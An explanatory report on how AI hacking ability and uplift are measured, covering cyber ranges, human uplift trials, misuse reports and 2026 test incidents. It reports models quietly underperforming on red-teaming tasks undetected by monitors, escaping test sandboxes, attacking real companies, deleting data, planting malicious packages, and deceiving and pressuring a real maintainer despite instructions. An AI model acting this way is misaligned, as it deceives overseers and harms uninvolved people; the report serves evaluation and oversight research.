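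Repeated attempts raise the chance of success here, as they do with jailbreaks. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent runs would succeed at least once in five runs about 83% of the time. How many tries an attacker gets depends on the target. NIST contrasts an exploit that an attacker can debug on their own machine with one aimed at a closely monitored system, where the first failure might give the attack away. Testers should report the success rate per run as well as the budget, so that readers can calculate the odds for the number of tries they expect an attacker to get.

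**Contamination.** A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may look them up during the test if it has internet access. NIST recommends keeping test questions private. Published benchmarks often include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark and keep it out of their training data.

Sperisen and colleagues found a less obvious form of contamination when one model used progress that another had already made on the same target. Unless testers restore the target after every run, part of a model's score may reflect an earlier model's work. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may likewise make the next attack easier.

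**Human comparison times.** AISI estimates how long each task in its capped set would take a human expert, then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of the longest tasks it can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year rather than nearly threefold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

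The human times are rough because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those six under timed conditions. Models also fail at some things that people do quickly. But the general direction doesn't depend on one test. Results from METR, an evaluation organisation, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software work.

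### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Performance was still improving at the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced full takeovers in more runs.

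Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on computers that control industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result didn't show how well it could attack the industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Ten runs are too few to show that the later version was twice as good at The Last Ones, but completing Cooling Tower for the first time is clear progress.

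Both ranges were easy targets. The attacker started with access to the network, AISI had left a route in The Last Ones for it to find, and no security team was watching. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it was inside their networks, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against strong defences.

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and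 GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it planted no route to compromise, so the models had to find weaknesses that its designers had missed.

| Model | Completed runs in which it solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None solved | None solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

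GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20, so a perfect record over 12 runs doesn't prove that a model always succeeds. But the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

AISI was especially struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before. Much of the press coverage focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that comparing this time with the five months of building doesn't show how long human hackers would have needed, because building and attacking are different tasks.

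The result has several limits, most of which AISI states itself:

- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement within the network separately in the next version.
- No security team was monitoring the network or responding to alarms, so the test could not show whether the models would stay hidden or keep their access.
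- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
- GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as an "enterprise network" that had been through threat modelling and a security design review. Many small firms have had neither, so the result is still relevant to them even though the test network had no live security team. AISI also reports that a model showed similar skills in a real computing system, where it found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The search cost under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought that a routine review would probably have missed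 it.

### How quickly the tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too close to 100% for their scores to separate them. Hacking tests have been reaching that point within months. Zero Energy took five months to make, and a model beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI's capped tasks were nearly saturated by the time it tested Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest ones every time. Because the model never failed these, AISI could not tell at what task length its reliability would start to drop.

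In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, published in July, Constantin (2026) quoted a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin stands to gain commercially if people think public tests are worthless, but the scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also suggest that AI is outgrowing these tests.

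A saturated benchmark can still show differences between models if testers record time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had a perfect success rate on Zero Energy, but the newer model typically needed less than half the time and money. Testers can also keep a benchmark useful for longer by refreshing it, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, but they must then rerun older models to compare them with newer ones.

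Saturation matters less when a test is meant to sort models into two groups. The classified US benchmark needs to be accurate around its threshold, so it doesn't matter much if the models well above it all get full marks. Saturation matters far more to a government trying to judge how fast attackers' tools are improving, because scores that have reached 100% stop rising even if the tools keep getting better.

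### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Hacking ability covers several skills, which don't necessarily improve together. Exploiting a flaw is easier to measure than finding one, because a computer can usually check whether an exploit works. When a model reports a possible vulnerability, a person has to confirm that it's real, new and serious, and a hundred reports may contain three that matter. A benchmark with a list of known flaws avoids that work, but it counts a correct report of an unlisted flaw as a mistake unless a person reviews it. Test scores could therefore show clear progress in exploiting flaws while progress in finding them remained uncertain.

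A model that is much better at exploiting known flaws mainly threatens organisations that are slow to install updates, since fixes already exist. One that is much better at finding unknown flaws also threatens organisations that update promptly, but it is more useful to software maintainers, who can use it to find the flaws first.

### Models that hold back

Switching off the safeguards removes filters and reduces refusals, but a model can still do worse work than it is capable of. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed without saying so on some safety research, including red-teaming and exploit tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

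This brings back the problem that switching off the safeguards was supposed to solve. A tester can count open refusals in the record, but a model that tries half-heartedly and reports that the task was too hard leaves a record much like that of a model without the skill.

If a model holds back even modestly on a test, a middling score can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the rebuilt ExploitBench. Suppose, for illustration, that it solved only three-quarters of what it could have. Its true ability would then be 52%, and a developer who used 50% as a danger line would wrongly place the model below it.

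The possibility that a model held back matters much less for high scores. GPT-6 Astra got in on every completed run of Zero Energy, so holding back could at most have made it slower and more expensive.

Testers can look for the problem by running the same hacking tasks under several descriptions, such as a defensive audit, a training exercise and a danger assessment, and comparing the scores. A large gap would be a warning sign, but a small one would be only partly reassuring, because a model might object to the hacking itself and hold back equally in every version. In that case, it may help to train the model further on similar tasks, which NIST already lists as a form of elicitation, or to have an expert check the failed attempts for working solutions that the model dropped.

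### What a high score shows about risk

A high score in a range shows that the model can turn a general goal into a working attack on that kind of network, without human help and at a known price. OpenAI's most serious rating for hacking ability, "Critical", depends partly on this ability. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened, critical real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

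Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is more reserved. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities and could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". This may be consistent with AISI's findings, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had good security by ordinary standards, and Irregular's toughest targets may have been even more secure. A developer whose rating depends on the word should publish its definition, because the same model could otherwise receive different ratings.

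The price of an attack matters as well as its success rate. NIST points out that some victims are currently safe because attacking them isn't worth an expert's time. At a median of $168 per break-in, companies with networks no stronger than Zero Energy's would largely lose that protection. An attacker would still have to bypass the safeguards, and might have to pay for many failed attempts against networks that are larger or better monitored.

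A capability score doesn't measure uplift. AI may also be helping defenders at the same time, as Sperisen and colleagues note, and a test with only an attacker can't measure that.

The evidence is weakest for stealth. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although the newer model improved in both other categories. If that pattern holds, the models are getting better at breaking in faster than at going unnoticed, and a company with an alert security team may be safer than the Zero Energy results suggest.

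AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the model's ability, since more money, better tools or another attempt could only reveal more of it. But the model might do worse against a live company, where somebody might notice the intrusion in the first hour. To find out, testers would have to put active defenders in the range, as AISI and Sperisen and colleagues both recommend. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The same model might fail against a bank's security team but succeed against a small manufacturer with nobody on duty at night.

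## Experiments comparing people with and without a model

The hacking tests described so far show what a model can do by itself. A criminal with the same model might do worse, because they don't know what to ask for, or better, because they can tell when the model is wasting its time. To find out, researchers give the same task to two similar groups of people and let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference between their results:

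uplift = average result with the model − average result with the baseline tools

A rise from 20% to 60% is an uplift of 40 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, U, that divides the two results instead of subtracting them. The difference between the results can be negative, which is one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

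### Designing a fair comparison

The groups shouldn't differ in skill or motivation, so researchers normally assign people to them at random. NeuroGrid, a hacking contest, didn't assign its teams this way. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without them. But a team able to connect an agent to the contest platform may have been better at hacking to begin with. Reports of the contest also differ on who benefited. Help Net Security found the largest advantage in solve rate among lower-ranked teams, while Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, described weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. The organiser, Hack The Box, presents the results as guidance for security leaders in its briefing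 *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, but such a comparison can't support that guidance.

The choice of participants determines which attackers the result applies to. A trial with novices shows whether a model could turn amateurs into attackers, and a trial with professionals shows whether the model would make existing attackers more productive. Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or security staff, whose motives differ. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running one. An interviewee from an AI company expected a model to give little help to someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning.

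The comparison group's tools also vary. Some trials allow only a basic web search, while others provide human experts or other software. Search engines now have AI built in, so even a basic web search involves AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, adds that people in the comparison group may use a chatbot after hours. Both kinds of AI use tend to make the measured uplift too small.

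The number of people needed depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people for a 95% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 50% takes about 28 people per group, but a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 325. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for the 95% chance because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They suggest planning for the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. A trial of that size, with 28 people per group, would detect a doubling less than one time in five, although a doubling of successful attacks would matter a great deal. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants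 in total.

### Three cyber trials

Only three published experiments appear to have compared people attacking computers with and without a model under controlled conditions. There may also be unpublished ones. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials, and the researchers who ran three of them did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the earliest experiment, which is now mostly of historical interest. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices, who had a technical background but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither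 difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could explain some of the novices' gain, but some people may have had to rush the second hour to get to a meeting. Having half the volunteers start with the model would have dealt with most of these problems. Wan and colleagues acknowledge them and say that the study could detect only large effects.

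*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains. Half had chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest had no AI. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, the estimated uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

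This is weak evidence that the chatbots didn't help novices. By the formula above, detecting a rise from, say, 30% to 48% would take about 184 novices per group, more than the whole trial had. The gain was largest on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI helped with basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, but random assignment doesn't guarantee that the finishers in the two groups were alike.

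The safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards in place, and someone with a working jailbreak might have gained more.

The third trial used newer tools and found a much larger effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by penetration-testing experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this combination partly because it seldom refused authorised work. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network and report what they found, and experts scored each confirmed finding by its severity. The same agent also attacked the network once on its own.

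| Result | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Made findings inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested targets outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so luck is a very unlikely explanation even with so few people. Still, the best score, 158, came from someone working without AI. The agent also narrowed the range of attacks. Of the 13 people who used it to get into the internal network, 12 came in through the same application, and a defender who fixed it might have stopped most of them.

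Newer models and the switch from chatbots to an agent probably explain part of the difference from the RAND result. Scoring also matters, because RAND's headline result counts only completed attacks, so someone who failed at the last step scores the same as someone who failed at the first. Yu and colleagues gave credit for every finding, which lets a small trial detect differences among people who never finish. However, their trial covered only one network and one model. Its participants were recruited for a penetration-testing task, so it doesn't show how much a complete beginner would gain.

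Other studies of people hacking with AI lack a suitable comparison group. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university contest in which the organisers logged how participants used an AI assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows a single undergraduate with no hacking experience. On defence, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people got significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a model.

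### A full trial in biology, and how to read its null result

No cyber trial yet matches the best one in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 people with almost no lab experience into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76.

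Hong and colleagues registered their main question in advance and wrote the analysis code before they knew who was in which group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know either. These precautions matter because researchers who can choose among many outcomes afterwards will usually find one that looks significant.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The researchers had planned the trial expecting completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

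A null result like this can rule out only large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety test whether the effect falls within limits set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference". By that standard, the trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift but poor evidence against a twofold one. The trial also found signs of a modest benefit. People with the models did at least as well as people without them on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

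The result also applies only to models available from June to August 2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. For written tasks, by contrast, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Hacking is more like the written tasks because an agent can type the commands itself, so the laboratory result offers little reassurance about cyberattacks.

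### The case for making uplift trials routine

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to become as standard as benchmark scores. They argue that a safety decision depends on what people can do with a model, which neither benchmarks nor red teams measure. They call for trials with at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Developers would publish all three results, and regulators would set the level of uplift at which a model needs further review. Existing practice is far from this. Of the nine earlier evaluations they list, only Meta's concerned cyberattacks and only one had public data.

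Not everyone wants large trials. After a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes people's work instead of using statistical tests, because no regulator needed a yes-or-no answer. Detailed descriptions help developers decide what to fix, but regulators would need a yes-or-no answer if they adopted an uplift threshold, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

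The cost of these experiments is a weaker objection in cyber than in biology. The biology participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Yu and colleagues paid their 40 participants about $150 each, or about $6,000 in total, although experts also spent time building the network and checking 550 reported findings.

Delay is a much more serious problem. RAND published its cyber trial in May 2026, but Sperisen and colleagues reported that month that a publicly available agent could already solve the same challenges by April. Models can also change during a trial. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed the same model refusing more requests while the team was still planning a cyber study. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers a fixed version of the model.

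To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier human trials. Researchers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a danger threshold. This could work eventually, but three cyber trials with different tasks and scoring are far too few to estimate the weights. The method would also fail once models saturated the benchmarks, because two models with full marks would get the same prediction.

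In any trial, ethics requires researchers to use a stand-in task, as red teams do. They can't fully check whether it predicts the real crime without measuring the real crime too. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing the stand-in against other, similar tasks first. This is less of a problem for cyber researchers, because a practice network can closely resemble a real one. They need to isolate that network, though, because many people with an agent strayed outside the permitted targets in the most recent trial.

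### When the agent can attack alone

The most fundamental objection to human trials is that they add little when the agent is capable. If a novice only has to start the agent and wait, as was nearly true when Sperisen and colleagues retested RAND's challenges, the novice will do about as well as the agent would alone, and a cheap automated test can measure that sooner.

The trial by Yu and colleagues partly supports this objection. The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it. But it spent its time collecting findings on the outer machines and never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people with the same agent did. One participant moved the agent from an application where it was stuck to another, which led to a way in. Another believed the agent's report that no options remained, and stopped. A single run is weak evidence of what the agent could do alone.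 The newest models also need less steering, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over a harder practice network in every completed run.

It makes sense to test the agent alone first. If it reliably completes the attack, a human trial of that task would add little beyond confirming that beginners can set the agent up. If it fails or gets stuck, a trial can show whether a person's help would let it continue. Trials with people are also useful for parts of a crime that practice networks leave out, such as choosing a victim or deceiving an employee.

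### When the baseline improves

Uplift can fall without any change in the model if the comparison group has better tools. In the latest cyber trial, the people without AI reasonably represent attackers of a few years ago. Attackers today can use the same inexpensive agent as the other group, 65% of whom got into the internal network. If a new trial gave such an agent to its comparison group and 65% again got in, even a model that succeeded every time could show an uplift of only 35 percentage points.

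The same thing happens when rival models catch up. Suppose that 10% of people succeed with a search engine, and that five developers in turn release models, each raising the success rate 8 percentage points above the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully report an uplift of 8 points, even though the success rate has risen from 10% to 50% overall. Detecting even the first increase would take about 480 people per group, so each developer might well report no significant uplift. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

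Testers could avoid this problem by reporting uplift against two baselines. The first is the best tools that attackers can already get. It is the right comparison for deciding whether to release one more model, because it shows what withholding that model would achieve. The second is a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, which shows how much attackers' abilities have grown in total. A rival's model should count in the first baseline only as far as attackers can get help from it, so a powerful model behind strong safeguards should count for much less than one that anybody can download. The AISI trends report already includes results from running AISI's cyber tasks on leading open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and testers could use such results to decide when to update the first baseline.

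## Evidence from outside the laboratory: misuse and test accidents

Tests before release can only predict how a model will affect real computer systems. More direct evidence comes from reports of attackers using AI models, and from accidents in which a model attacked real organisations during a test.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations. They targeted about 30 in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), and automated 80–90% of the work from reconnaissance to collecting data. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

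A capability test could have shown that the model had the skills for this campaign, but not that anyone would choose to use it. The state-backed group presumably had skilled hackers of its own, yet it used a foreign company's product even though that company could monitor and ban its accounts. It must have thought the labour saved was worth that risk. The campaign also showed that the product's safeguards could fail against a serious attacker, at least for a time.

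NIST's arithmetic for automation gives a rough idea of the saving. If a model takes over 80% of an attacker's time, the same staff can mount five times as many attacks, and at 90%, ten times as many. These are probably overestimates, because a model that carries out 80% of an operation may save less than 80% of the human time. People still have to choose targets and check the model's work.

The espionage account is one of several reports on misuse that Anthropic has published since March 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These case studies are good evidence of what some attackers do, but they can't show how common misuse is, because they include only the cases that Anthropic caught and chose to describe.

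### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees attacks from the victims' side, whichever model the attackers used. In November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used agent software designed for red-teaming. They ran it on cheap open models or on models they accessed through illegal resellers. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers without these tools, and they cost little to run at scale.

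The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It says the tools provide "an uplift in capability" but give the typical attacker no new capability. Both can be true if the uplift is mostly what NIST calls automation, where the same attackers make more attempts. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

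According to Martin, the FBI also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, which the NCSC then considered the predominant tool. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in early November, experts had not yet seen an increase in the exploitation of newly found software flaws to match the surge in flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Attacks can rise even if the exploitation of new flaws doesn't, because intruders often don't need a new flaw. The NCSC gives the examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface.

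VulnCheck's percentage is also a poor measure of harm. If it stayed at 1.4% while recorded flaws rose from 50,000 a year to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws would double from 700 to 1,400. The percentage also counts flaws rather than victims, so an attacker who used one old flaw against 10,000 companies would hardly affect it.

### What reports of misuse miss

Reports of misuse include only the attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC says that current tools are "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, which fits GPT-6 Astra's middling score on Irregular's evasion tests. But the NCSC is less likely to learn of quiet attacks, so the cases it sees would look noisy even if some attackers had learned to avoid detection.

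A developer can monitor its own service but not an open model on an attacker's computer. If the developer's account controls improve and criminals switch to open models, its reports will show less misuse even if the number of attacks hasn't changed. The attackers may not lose much capability by switching. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

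The reports also don't show what would have happened without AI. Attackers reportedly used Artex in a break-in at the European Commission in October 2026, but nobody can rerun the attack without it. If basic security would have stopped most of the attacks the NCSC saw, many of the victims were probably also vulnerable to hackers without AI. AI may mainly have made it more likely that someone would attack them.

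### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In 2024, the researchers Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry proposed a three-stage framework for judging how likely a malicious use of AI is. The stages help relate these reports to tests done before release.

| Stage | Question | Typical cyber evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the model do this at all? | One successful attack in a test | How often it works and at what cost |
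| Performance | How well does the model do it? | Repeated runs on a cyber range, uplift trials | Whether attackers would choose it |
| Observed use | Do attackers use it in practice? | Incident reports, banned accounts | Hidden use, and what newer models will allow |

The espionage campaign shows how evidence of observed use can expose a weakness in a performance test. RAND's uplift trial, which began in September 2025, gave novices chatbots and found generally insignificant effects. While the trial was still running, Anthropic published its account of the campaign, in which hackers had given most of the work to an agent. The results don't contradict each other, because the hackers were far more skilled than RAND's novices. But the trial tested chatbot use when capable attackers had already switched to agents. Testers who follow incident reports can choose tools and tasks that match current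 attacks.

A model's strong performance on hacking tests is harder to interpret when nobody has observed attackers using it. The safeguards may be working, attackers may not have learned to use the model yet, or they may be using it undetected. A developer therefore shouldn't lower its estimate of the model's hacking ability just because nobody has reported an attack with it. Evidence of misuse also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, since attackers usually can't use it before release.

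### The test accidents of 2026

In 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real targets during cyber tests.

| Disclosed by | Models | What happened | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Several OpenAI models | The models broke out of an isolated test environment | Not intended |
| Anthropic, July and September | Four Claude models | The models got into outside systems in four incidents | On by mistake |
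| AISI, August | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs | On deliberately |
| Meta, August | One Meta model | The model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service | On by mistake |
| Google, September | Gemini | The model got into three companies' systems | On by mistake |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's 21 July disclosure and urges other developers to review their own tests. Anthropic later called the OpenAI case the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", so it was presumably connected to the July break-in during which leading AI agents refused to help Hugging Face's defenders.

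The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases involved test environments built by Irregular. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving Meta's model internet access. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta comparing the model's actions to the cases other companies had reported.

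Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's sensitive data. The company was fictional, but its name matched a real internet domain that Irregular had missed in its checks. The models also had internet access, and in a small fraction of runs they attacked the real site. Irregular had told the models where to find the simulated target on its own network, but according to Anthropic, none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope.

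Google's case dates from May 2026. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini guessed a password in one run and used login details it found publicly in two others. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did no damage. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few large AI developers yet to disclose such a lapse.

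Some of Anthropic's incidents were more serious. According to its September assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

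In AISI's accident, by contrast, testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it warns that in several cases harm was avoided only narrowly and through human vigilance. Most cyber ranges have no people to deceive, so the attempt is rare evidence of how a model deals with a real person.

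Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Irregular says its own incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI's agents had internet access by design and some of its prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI's runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts online that later agents found and used.

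### Mistaken identity or misalignment

Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, and Irregular thinks its incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. On this view, the models attacked real companies because the testers had made those companies look like part of the exercise. Anthropic took much the same position in July, largely because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

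By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them outputs from the incident without the earlier context. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with stronger clues that the environment was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

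AISI's investigators reached a similar conclusion about the attack on the open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The model then continued in a simulation with no internet access.

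With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models the investigators compared also often attacked, even though they had acknowledged the harm when asked about similar evidence. The exception was Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. For most of the models, how much their actions differed from their answers depended on how the investigators phrased the question.

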